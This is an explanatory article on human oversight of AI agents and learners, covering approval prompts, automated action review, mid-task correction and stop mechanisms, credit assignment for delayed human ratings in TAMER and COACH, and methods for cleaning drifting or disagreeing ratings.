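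Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover any Python program, which can do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

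Experienced users may supervise agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That approach works when an agent drifts slowly in the wrong direction, but it doesn't protect against a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

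The clicks are also poor feedback, because a learner that treated every approval as a good rating would mostly learn that people click "approve". A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries at most about 0.2 bits of information, while a verdict on a plan, with 39% rejections, carries almost one bit.

Habituation changes the result of the grasping example, which assumed that the operator fixes every bad grasp the software flags. Suppose the operator notices 90% of the flagged bad grasps at 80 calls per shift, but only 70% at 230 calls. The lower threshold flags 38 bad grasps instead of 32, but the operator catches about 27 instead of 29. Beyond some point, asking more often makes the system less safe as well as slower.

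Both companies have responded by having a model review actions first. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Trębacz and colleagues report that in an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode, but only 3 did with automated review.

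Anthropic published its comparison to support making auto mode the default. In real use, among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In the experiment, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

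An agent can also ask better questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it. According to The Decoder, about 35% of these stops offer a choice between approaches, and 11% seek approval for an action. A choice between approaches resembles the plans that users often reject, and is harder to answer without thinking than a request for approval.

### Messages that arrive mid-task

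When people interrupt Claude Code, about a third of the time they want to supply missing technical context or a correction. Suppose a developer mistakenly asks an agent to copy twelve tables into database A instead of B. After six tables, the developer notices and types "use the other database".

LangChain's *Double texting* documents four ways to handle such a message. They are available for agents built with LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, but only in LangGraph's deployment product, not the open-source version.

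| Policy | What the software does | Result for the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Refuses the new message while the run continues | All twelve tables go into A, and the developer has to write again |
| Enqueue (the default) | Finishes the run, then handles the message | All twelve tables go into A before the agent reads the correction |
| Interrupt | Halts the run, keeps its progress and adds the message | The agent can switch to B, but A holds six tables and perhaps part of a seventh |
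| Roll back | Halts the run and discards its progress, including the original request | The agent reads "use the other database" without the request it refers to, and A still holds the tables |

Interrupting fits this message best, but LangChain warns that the agent may have started a tool call without finishing it, and that developers may have to handle or remove the partial call. Removing the call from the agent's record doesn't remove a partly written table from database A. The agent has to check what is there before it continues, or it may put tables seven to twelve in B and leave the first six in A.

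Rolling back suits a message that replaces the whole request. LangChain's *Rollback Concurrent* demonstrates it with a question about the weather in San Francisco, followed by one about New York. Rolling back works here because the second question makes sense alone and looking up the weather changes nothing in the outside world. Neither is true of the migration. Queueing suits messages that add to the request, such as "then update the documentation".

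Current coding agents mostly offer a choice between queueing and a softer form of interruption called steering. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, written for developers who build on its Copilot agent, explains that the software holds a steering message until just before the next call to the language model, then adds it to the conversation. If a tool is running, the message waits until the tool has finished. This avoids half-finished tool calls, but if the agent has started one script that copies all twelve tables, the correction arrives only after the last table has been copied.

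Products differ in how they handle messages sent mid-task by default. GitHub's developer kit queues them, and GitHub advises reserving steering for corrections. VS Code steers by default, according to Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code*, and a menu also offers "Add to Queue" and "Stop and Send". Copilot's command-line version has no separate queue, and GitHub treats anything the user types mid-task as steering. Codex users can press Tab to queue a message for the next turn, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a setting that makes either behaviour the default and a key combination that reverses it for a single message.

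Queued instructions can go stale because they refer to the situation when the person wrote them. Suppose the developer sees no reaction to "use the other database" and sends it again. The agent finishes copying into A, reads the first message and copies everything into B. Then it reads the second message, and "the other database" now means A. Showing people the queue helps them catch this, and VS Code lets them reorder pending messages.

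A turn can also end before a steering message is delivered. GitHub's software then moves the message to the front of the queue, where it starts its own turn. Lin's (2026) *feat(app-server): turn/steer API* sets a stricter rule for Codex. The software returns an error if no turn is active, and a message can specify the turn it belongs to, which must match the one now running. The person may have to write again, but the agent won't apply an old correction to a new task. Naming the database in the message would help under any policy, since "copy all twelve tables to B" means the same thing an hour later.

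A stop command can't wait in a queue. If "stop" is queued behind the migration, the agent reads it only after the migration has finished, and under the reject policy the agent never reads it. Steering is also too slow if the stop has to wait for a running tool. A stop button should therefore act directly on the software that runs the agent and its tools, without relying on the language model to read and follow the command.

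VS Code's "Stop and Send" cancels the current request and sends the new message right away. Microsoft warns that stopping doesn't undo completed actions. Users can restore their workspace files from a checkpoint, a saved earlier state, but this doesn't reverse changes to external services. If database A runs on an external service, the six tables stay there until someone deletes them.

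## Which behaviour does a late rating refer to?

A key press for "bad" doesn't specify which behaviour it rates, so the software has to infer that from its timing, unlike a message such as "copy all twelve tables to B", which means the same thing whenever it arrives. This was easy in the broom task because the arm waited for a rating before it moved. But many robots and game-playing agents keep acting during the time the operator needs to see what happened, judge it and press the key.

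Suppose a robot drives along a corridor and makes one decision per second. It clips a doorframe 8.3 seconds into the run and backs off. The operator's "bad" rating arrives at 10 seconds, when the robot is turning correctly through the door. Software that attaches each rating to the latest action will punish the robot for the turn. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier behaviour a piece of feedback refers to.

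The problem is worse for robots that decide quickly. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the typical human delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a rating could refer to any decision from about 6 to 24 steps back.

### TAMER: spreading the credit

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, described TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework on which much later work builds. TAMER spreads the credit for a rating across past moments instead of trying to find the one the operator meant. It assumes a probability distribution for the operator's delay, and each moment's credit is the probability that it was the target. According to Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*,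 research on response times in visual search tasks inspired the distribution.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, adapted the method to neural networks that learn from images. Suppose the learner was in state $s$ and took action $a$ between times $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the press came at time $T$. If the press refers to that state and action, the delay was between $T - t_2$ and $T - t_1$. The credit $w$ is the probability of a delay in that range, given the assumed density $p$:

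$$w = \int_{T - t_2}^{T - t_1} p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4.0 seconds is equally likely and that no other delay occurs. The density is therefore 1/3.8 inside that range. For the press at 10 seconds, the credits are:

| Time | What the robot did | Delay if this was the target | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 s | Turned through the door | 0–1 s | 0.8/3.8 = 0.21 |
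| 8–9 s | Clipped the frame | 1–2 s | 1/3.8 = 0.26 |
| 7–8 s | Steered towards the frame | 2–3 s | 0.26 |
| 6–7 s | Drove straight ahead | 3–4 s | 0.26 |
| Before 6 s | Drove straight ahead | over 4 s | 0 |

The turn gets slightly less credit because nobody could have reacted to its last 0.2 seconds.

Deep TAMER then trains a reward model $\hat{H}$ to predict the operator's rating $h$ for each state and action. The credit determines how much each prediction error counts:

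$$\ell = w\,\left[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\right]^2.$$

If the model predicts 0 for all four moments and the rating is −1, every error is 1, so each weighted loss equals its credit. The update lowers the prediction for the harmless turn almost as much as it lowers the prediction for the crash.

It is therefore hard to tell from one press which moment was bad. The method relies on many presses in which the surrounding behaviour varies. If the robot turns through ten other doors and the operator praises it, those ratings outweigh the blame wrongly assigned to turning, while crashes continue to receive bad ratings. But if the robot always speeds up just before it crashes, the ratings can't separate the two unless the operator also rates some stretches in which the robot speeds up and nothing goes wrong.

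The version of TAMER that Li and colleagues describe multiplies each rating by the credit and adds up the results, so a single "bad" gives the crash a target of −0.26, and several quick presses move the target further below zero. In Deep TAMER the target stays at −1, and the credit only changes how strongly the model moves towards it. Repeated presses therefore count as a stronger opinion in the first version and mostly as greater certainty in Deep TAMER.

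Deep TAMER learned the Atari game Bowling from 15 minutes of ratings, often scoring higher than the people who trained it. It also reused the weighted ratings from a buffer, so the result doesn't show how much the delay model contributed.

### Does "good" mean good, or better than usual?

Even when the software matches a rating to the right moment, it still has to interpret the rating. TAMER treats a rating as a sample of a fixed reward function, in which the same action in the same state always deserves the same score. According to course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, the trainer already has long-term effects in mind, so the rating is a full judgement of the behaviour. TAMER therefore picks the action with the highest predicted rating and doesn't add up predicted ratings over future steps.

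MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people rate this way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green cells but wasn't the shortest. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50.

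People gave the first step of that route an average rating of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. On average, they praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticised it otherwise.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore interprets a rating as an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour:

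$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi$ is the value of following the policy from the start. Suppose a robot can take three routes worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The middle route has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1 while the robot nearly always takes the worst route, but 2 − 3 = −1 once it has learned the best one. The advantage of any route also shrinks towards zero as the robot adopts it, which would explain why trainers praise less over time, though they may also get tired.

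COACH needs no reward model because it applies the rating $f$ directly to the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

The two readings differ most when people's standards rise. *Pref-GUIDE* describes a search task in which people first reward the agent for exploring and later penalise the same exploration because they now expect the agent to head for the target. A TAMER model trained on all these ratings will predict a value between the early and late ones, so it lags behind the operator's current view. Under COACH's reading, both ratings were correct when the operator gave them, because the policy had changed by the time of the second.

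The dog experiment supports this only in part. A dog that was already "alright" didn't get better or worse in the third round, so its step should have had an advantage of about zero, but it got the lowest average rating of the three, although the difference from the "good" group wasn't significant. People seem to judge behaviour against both the goal and what the learner usually does.

MacGlashan and colleagues also found a case where praise made TAMER perform worse. They taught a wheeled robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward. If the model had predicted a score of 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a single +1 would have lowered the 5, perhaps below 3. COACH avoids this because any positive rating makes staying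 more likely.

This failure comes partly from adding up rapid presses. If the only ratings were +1 and −1, praise under Deep TAMER's loss could never pull a prediction below another action's score in this way, because +1 is already the highest target. Trainers' rising standards would still be a problem. COACH learned all five behaviours in the robot study and TAMER learned three, but one of the paper's authors did the training, using strategies that suit COACH.

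COACH's proof that training reaches a local optimum assumes that people's ratings match the advantage or long-run value. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that the practical version can learn a poor policy because it ignores discounting. Suppose a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of waiting. A reward of 8 after ten steps is then worth only about 2.8 now, so the learner should prefer an immediate reward of 5. If the operator's ratings equal these rewards, COACH chooses the 8.

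Shah and colleagues add the missing discount and prove that their version converges whether ratings express immediate reward, agreement with a target policy, or advantage. The proof assumes that the trainer follows one of these schemes consistently, so it does not cover an operator who mixes them, as the dog ratings suggest people do. An advantage rating can also go out of date, since it compares an action with a policy that training may already have replaced.

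### When the assumed delay is wrong

In the corridor, the operator took 1.7 seconds to react to the crash. If the software had assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, it would have applied the rating entirely to the turn instead of the crash. A wide window allows for slow reactions but also applies the rating to more behaviour that didn't prompt it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) covers takeovers, which can also come late.

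No single window suits a whole session, because the delay depends on how hard the operator is concentrating and how complicated the situation is. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of delay using simulated operators who rated an agent's moves in a maze. Adding the ratings to the task's own rewards sped up learning when the ratings arrived immediately. With delays of up to two steps, the agent did no better than one that received no ratings.

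Their own method spread each rating over recent steps and kept working even though its delay model was wrong. The model gave delays of zero, one and two steps equal probability, when the true probabilities were 30%, 60% and 10%. This result is encouraging, but the model still covered every delay that occurred, so an operator who looks away for five seconds would be a harder test. The agent could also learn from the task's rewards, which a system trained only on ratings can't do.

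The model can also fail when a rating comes early. An operator who sees the robot heading for the doorframe may press "bad" before it hits. If they mean the steering, the formula can still credit the right behaviour. If they mean the crash they expect, it can't, because behaviour that starts after the press always has a weight of zero. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) distinguishes feedback on past actions from guidance about future ones. An early press may be guidance, but the software records it as feedback. A separate "don't do that" button would let the operator distinguish the two.

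Fast tasks leave less room for error in matching ratings to behaviour. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people trained agents in three games. The researchers also ran a version of Deep TAMER for comparison, keeping the window of 0.2 to 4 seconds for Bowling but shortening it to 0.2 to 1 second for the two maze games. In hide-and-seek, the faster maze game, people with quicker reflexes tended to train better agents. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those people's ratings matched the agent's behaviour more closely.

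### What later systems do about delay

Some later work keeps TAMER's approach. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) studied spoken "yes" and "no" feedback and spread each rating over the three most recent steps using a gamma distribution, which has a single peak and a long tail. They also tested whether tone of voice reflected an action's advantage, and found that loudness was significantly related to advantage for only 3 of 14 teachers. They measured advantage against the best possible policy, so this does not directly test COACH.

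COACH replaces the distribution with a fixed lag and a trace, a running record of recent decisions that fades over time. On the wheeled robot, the software looked back six decisions, or about 0.2 seconds, and then gave less credit to older ones. For ratings of +1 and −1, the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. A third button gave +4, and its credit took almost four minutes to halve. Since each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, this button could reward the whole session. The trainer pressed it after using the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, to reinforce everything the robot had done on the way.

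The buttons let the operator choose how far back a rating applies, which a system cannot infer from a single press, whatever delay distribution it uses. But the operator also has to remember which button to press, and pressing the wrong one rewards minutes of unrelated behaviour.

When Arumugam, Lee and colleagues adapted COACH to neural networks and Minecraft in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), they kept the fixed lag. They needed a lag of just over one second, about five times the original, and described the right value as specific to the trainer and the task. They also cut the continuous trace into short windows that each end at a rating, so a rating can't affect behaviour from before its window.

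GUIDE simplifies the problem further by using a fixed delay for each game. People give continuous scores by moving a mouse along a scale, and the software shifts all the scores back by 2 seconds for Bowling and 1 second for the maze games. Zhang and colleagues chose these delays by testing the games on themselves, then used them for all 50 participants. The recordings hold one score every half second, so if a participant takes 1.5 seconds to respond in a maze game, every score is attached one entry too late.

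GUIDE's success rate in the maze games was up to 40 percentage points higher than the Deep TAMER variant's across all participants. But GUIDE also used richer ratings and the games' own rewards, so the comparison can't show that a constant shift is better than a distribution. A short calibration task could measure each person's delay before training starts, but it wouldn't detect later lapses of attention.

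Brain signals might avoid much of the delay, because the operator doesn't have to decide on a rating and press a button. Poole and Lee review systems that detect the brain's automatic response to seeing an error, which typically includes a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive one at 200 to 500. But the operator has to wear electrodes, and more of the ratings are wrong because a classifier has to pick the response out of a noisy recording.

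Software agents often don't need a delay model because they can label their actions. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a memory system that retrieves past fixes for programming problems and later receives reports on whether they helped. If a report includes the retrieval's identifier, the system links the two with a confidence of 1. Otherwise it looks for a recent retrieval from a matching session, repository and project, and links the report to the best match with a confidence of 0.75. If nothing matches, it makes no link.

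An identifier works equally well after a minute or a day, whereas a delay distribution would have to cover both. The 0.75 confidence is a fixed setting, not a measured success rate. If a developer works on several similar bugs at once, many links at that confidence could be wrong, so a designer should check a sample by hand before training on the links.

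## How can software clean ratings that drift and disagree?

Even when software attaches a rating to the right behaviour, the same person might rate that behaviour differently ten minutes later, and someone else might disagree. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*. They showed 90 online crowdworkers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers clicked "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the last 100 clips were the same as the first 100.

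| Type of rating | Workers agreed with themselves | Expected from random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.3% | 50% |
| Scalar, same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scalar, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scalar, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column assumes that a random clicker picks every option equally often. Real people favour some scores, which makes accidental agreement more likely.

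Binary ratings are more consistent than scalar ratings only if scalar ratings must match almost exactly to count as consistent. A worker whose opinion of a clip falls from 9 to 6 will give a different scalar score, but may click "good" both times. If workers had fixed opinions and sometimes clicked the wrong button at random, 76.3% agreement would mean an error rate of about 14%, because two clicks agree when both are right or both are wrong ($0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$). Collecting more answers would average out these errors.

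But the workers also drifted. For 74 of the 90 people, the average rating changed by more than about 10% between the two halves, and 48 of them became more generous. The change was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 binary raters and 27 of the 45 scalar raters. The robot can't have caused this because the clips were identical. The trainers described earlier became stricter as their agents improved, so a filter has to handle drift in either direction.

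The average binary rater's ratings differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the other binary raters. The figure was higher for scalar raters, at 84.4%, partly because a finer scale makes differences easier to detect.

People can be inconsistent in comparisons too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They picked the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The sample is too small to establish the difference, but the result fits the idea that software should not rely too heavily on slight preferences.

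### Finding each rater's own dividing line

TAMER, the framework that learns to predict people's ratings, works badly with scores from 0 to 10 because even a terrible move earns a reward of zero or more. Subtracting 5 from every score makes low scores negative, but it assumes that everyone considers 5 neutral. If a generous rater gives poor moves a 7, the robot learns that those moves are good.

Yu and colleagues' filter, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), estimates the dividing line from each person's own scores. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average into a positive and a negative group, then adds each later rating to whichever group keeps the two further apart. It measures this separation by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other. When one group lies entirely above the other, this equals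 the difference between their averages.

For example, a generous rater might have a positive group of 8, 9, 9 and 10, with an average of 9, and a negative group of 5, 6 and 7, with an average of 6, though STEADY would use more ratings than this. The next score is 7. Adding it to the positive group would lower that group's average to 8.6, leaving the two averages 2.6 apart. Adding it to the negative group would raise that group's average to 6.25, leaving them 2.75 apart. The second gap is larger, so STEADY labels this 7 as bad, while a fixed cut at 5 would label it as good.

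If a rating falls within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY also moves the lowest positive rating into the negative group and the highest negative rating into the positive one. This is meant to correct scores that were in the wrong group.

STEADY then gives the rating a weight:

$$c = 1 \pm a + b.$$

Here $a$ is the share of the rating's own group that lies between the two groups' averages, and $b$ is the share of that group that lies between its average and the rating. The sign is plus if the rating lies beyond its group's average, away from the other group, and minus if it lies on the side toward the other group. The learner receives $+c$ for a positive rating and $-c$ for a negative one.

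In a symmetrical positive group that doesn't overlap the other group, $a$ is about 0.5. The highest scores get a weight of about 2, scores just above the average get 1.5, and scores just below it get 0.5. But the lowest scores get about 1, because $b$ grows again towards the group's lower edge. The published formula therefore gives more weight to the most doubtful positive ratings than to typical ones just below the average. This looks unintended, and anyone implementing STEADY should check it.

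To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's ratings and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. The return (total reward) could range from −50 to 14.

| Alternative to STEADY | STEADY's lead in average return |
|---|---|
| Binary ratings | 4.22 |
| Scores above 5 count as good, the rest as bad | 4.99 |
| Raw scores minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Scores above the average of the last 20 count as good | 6.07 |

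All four differences were statistically significant. The binary ratings came from different people, so the comparison with them also reflects differences between the two groups. The other three comparisons use scores from the same people, so they test the filter more directly.

The moving average did worst, even though it was the only alternative that adapted to drift. A likely reason is that the clips followed the robot through whole attempts. Most moves in a successful attempt are good, but a moving average still labels roughly half of them as bad, because it removes changes in the robot's performance along with changes in the rater's standard.

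STEADY can make a similar mistake, because its initial split creates a negative group even if the first 20 moves were all good. It also never discards old ratings, so it adapts slowly if someone's usual score for a good move falls from 8 to 6. Borderline scores tend to join a large group, because one more rating barely changes its average. With 80 ratings of 9 and 20 ratings of 3, a new 5 joins the positive group, although it is closer to 3.

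The robot result covers one simple task, and the workers rated recordings instead of an agent that was learning from their ratings. No one in the study trained a robot over days, so how STEADY handles long-term drift remains unknown.

### Keeping the order and dropping the distances

STEADY still treats the distance between two scores as meaningful, but a rater may not see the step from 3 to 5 as equal to the step from 5 to 7. The R4 method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* uses only the order of the ratings. It draws one behaviour from each rating class, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and ranks them by the reward model's predictions. It then penalises differences between the predicted ranks and the human ones. If the model ranks the "neutral" behaviour lowest and the "bad" one in the middle, both ranks are off by one, and the loss is $(1^2 + 0^2 + 1^2)/3 \approx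 0.67$.

Raters can also change their classes during training. They might start with several grades of failure, then merge them into one "poor" class once the agent improves. In one study, eight people each chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. R4 still trained simulated robots better from their ratings than an older method that needs fixed boundaries between classes.

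R4's mathematical guarantees assume noise-free ratings, meaning that every behaviour in a higher class really is better than every behaviour in a lower one. A rater who gives the same clip a 6 and later a 7 breaks this assumption. Ignoring the distances between ratings solves uneven scales but not drift.

### Comparing only nearby moments

*Pref-GUIDE* deals with drift by comparing scores that the same person gave within a few seconds of each other. It uses mouse-scale ratings from 50 people in the GUIDE study. Each person rated Bowling for five minutes and two maze games, Find Treasure and hide-and-seek, for ten minutes each.

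Zhang and colleagues trained GUIDE's reward model to predict the scores directly, which works poorly when people's standards change. *Pref-GUIDE* shows pairs of similar-looking moments, at least 100 time steps apart, that the same person scored very differently.

The software takes ten consecutive scores, which cover about five seconds, and compares each score with every other, giving $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the software records a tie. Otherwise it records a preference for the moment with the higher score. A Bradley-Terry reward model then learns from the pairs.

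Suppose the scale runs from −1 to 1, so that scores less than 0.1 apart count as ties. An agent leaves a dead end, spots the treasure, heads towards it and then overshoots. The observer gives these scores:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Moment 8 ranks well above moment 1 but ties with moment 7, because 0.52 and 0.46 are only 0.06 apart. The other ties are 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 5 and 10, 6 and 7, and 6 and 9. The software therefore records 6 ties and 39 preferences.

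If the observer had been in a stricter mood and scored every moment 0.3 lower, all 45 labels would be the same, but a model that predicts the scores themselves would have learned a different value for each of the ten moments. Slow drift also hardly matters, because a standard that rises by 0.4 over ten minutes changes by only about 0.003 within a window.

Sudden changes are a bigger problem. Suppose the agent behaves equally well throughout the window, but the observer's standard rises by 0.4 halfway through. All 45 pairs should be ties, but 25 of them compare a moment before the change with one after it, and the software records each of these as a preference. Such a change could happen when the treasure first appears on screen, because the observer may then stop rewarding exploration and expect the agent to head straight for it.

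The time an observer takes to move the mouse can also create false preferences. If someone takes two seconds to move it from −0.3 to 0.5 after a single good decision, the software learns that each moment in those two seconds was better than the last. Shorter windows would reduce the effect of a sudden change in standards, but more of the rating differences within them would come from hand movement and fewer from real differences in behaviour.

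The 5% tie band may also be too narrow. On a scale from 0 to 10 it would be half a point wide, so every one-point difference would count as a preference. In the button-pressing study, people changed their score by at least one point on about three-quarters of the repeated clips. Those repeats were much further apart than five seconds, so scores within a window are probably more consistent, but *Pref-GUIDE* doesn't measure this. It suggests that a warm-up session could be used to set the window and tie band for each person.

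The number of pairs can overstate how much feedback people gave. A ten-minute session contains about 1,200 scores. The published procedure moves the window forward one score at a time, which produces more than 53,000 pairs, but only about 10,800 of them are different. Unless the software removes duplicates, neighbouring moments are paired up to nine times, but moments at opposite ends of a window are paired only once. Because the pairs reuse the same 1,200 scores, one lapse of attention can affect dozens of pairs.

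Comparing nearby moments also discards information about the overall level. If the agent plays badly for the first minute and well for the last, no pair compares those two minutes directly. The reward model has to connect them through chains of overlapping windows or similarities between situations. The moving average in the robot test had a related weakness.

### How well the windows worked

After the observers left, the agents kept training on the learned rewards for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. *Pref-GUIDE* reports results separately for all 50 observers and for the 15 who did best on six cognitive tests of skills such as reacting quickly and mentally rotating shapes.

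With the top 15 observers, windowed comparisons trained better agents than GUIDE's score prediction in all three games. Removing either the window or the tie band made the agents worse. But with all 50 observers, windowed comparisons did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Windowed comparisons can correct for a changing standard, but they don't help much if the observer isn't paying attention.

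Zhang and colleagues had used the same tests to show that people with higher scores tended to train better agents. The top 15 trained better agents on average, but the strength of the link is unclear. They report a correlation coefficient of 7.522, which must be an error because a correlation can't exceed 1.

### Harsh and lenient raters

Windowed comparisons cancel a constant difference in strictness, because a harsh observer lowers both scores in a pair. They don't help a developer who needs absolute scores, for example to tell whether an agent has improved since March.

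Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human reviewers who scored an AI agent that conducts job interviews. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second took over about half of each batch and scored 0.79 standard deviations lower. This lowered the average by about 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.40 standard deviations, which hid most of the agent's estimated improvement of 0.53 standard deviations from March to August.

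The correction relies on both reviewers having scored recordings from the same batches. The difference between their averages within a batch estimates the difference in strictness, as long as neither gets the harder recordings, and the software can add that difference to the stricter reviewer's ratings. If a new reviewer had replaced the old one completely, there would have been no way to tell whether lower ratings came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

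Overlap can't reveal drift that the reviewers share. If both become stricter by the same amount, the scores fall just as they would if the agent had become worse. To detect this, a developer can mix old recordings into each new batch, much as Yu and colleagues repeated their clips. If the scores for the old recordings fall, the reviewers have changed.

### What happens when raters vote

*Pref-GUIDE* also combines people's judgements. It trains a separate reward model on each observer's windowed comparisons. All 50 models then score each pair of moments, including pairs from games that other people rated. Each model contributes 1 if it scores the first moment higher, 0.5 if the scores show no clear difference and 0 if it scores the second higher. The average is the label used to train a final reward model. If 32 models score the first moment higher, 10 score the second higher and 8 show no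 clear difference, the label is (32 + 4)/50 = 0.72.

Like the graded labels described earlier, a label of 0.72 corresponds to a best-fitting reward gap of $\ln(0.72/0.28) \approx 0.94$. A simple majority vote would give a label of 1, even though more than a third of the models did not support the winner.

Voting produced the best agents for both groups of observers. In the two maze games, these agents also beat agents that learned from detailed rewards written by experts. Averaging the votes worked better in these games than taking the majority vote or training one reward model on everybody's data, although *Pref-GUIDE* reports that the single model did better in Bowling.

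Some of the vote's advantage over individual models comes from having more data. In a maze game, an agent trained on one person's ratings has ten minutes of feedback, while the vote uses more than eight hours. The comparison with pooled data is fairer because both methods use the same recordings. It suggests that separate models for each person help when people disagree, at least in the maze games.

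The vote doesn't identify good raters. The 15 observers with the highest test scores made up 30% of the group and cast between 29.9% and 31.0% of the winning votes, depending on the game. *Pref-GUIDE* presents this as a sign of balance, but it also means the high scorers sided with the majority hardly more often than anyone else. The improvement therefore probably came from averaging out individual errors.

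### Giving reliable raters more weight

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates each rater's reliability from how often raters agree with each other, without knowing the right answers. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose the wrong clip in a pair 10% of the time, Chloe does so 40% of the time, and their errors are independent. Ana and Ben agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of pairs, but each agrees with Chloe on only $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 58\%$. The software can infer from these rates that Chloe is the least reliable.

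The method calculates the weights from a matrix of how the raters' answers vary together. In the example, the weights for Ana, Ben and Chloe are roughly in the ratio 0.8 to 0.8 to 0.2. If two more raters like Chloe joined, Ana and Ben could still outvote all three by 1.6 to 0.6. In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, the weighted vote usually produced more accurate labels than a simple majority, especially when error rates varied a lot.

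The simulated raters made independent errors, but real people can all make the same mistake, for example when a camera angle hides a collision. The method would then treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. It also assumes that most people want the same thing. A rater who opposes the majority on more than half the pairs gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as a vote for B. This makes sense if the person has mixed up the buttons, but not if they want something different.

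### Is it noise or a different opinion?

Suppose 50 people compare two routes for a delivery robot. Forty-five prefer the faster route, and five reject it because they noticed the robot driving over a power cable. The averaged label of 0.9 records the disagreement, but the policy picks the route with the highest reward, so it will choose the faster route every time, just as it would if all 50 people had preferred it.

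Disagreement is harder to interpret when only a few people rate each item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied hate-speech labels from three people per post and points out that a 2–1 split can't distinguish a real difference in standards from one person's misreading. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) suggests that when raters split over two chatbot answers, both answers may be acceptable.

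Repeating some items helps separate these cases. If the five people change their answers when they see the routes again, their first answers were probably noise. If they give the same answers and agree with one another on similar clips, they have probably seen or valued something the others did not.

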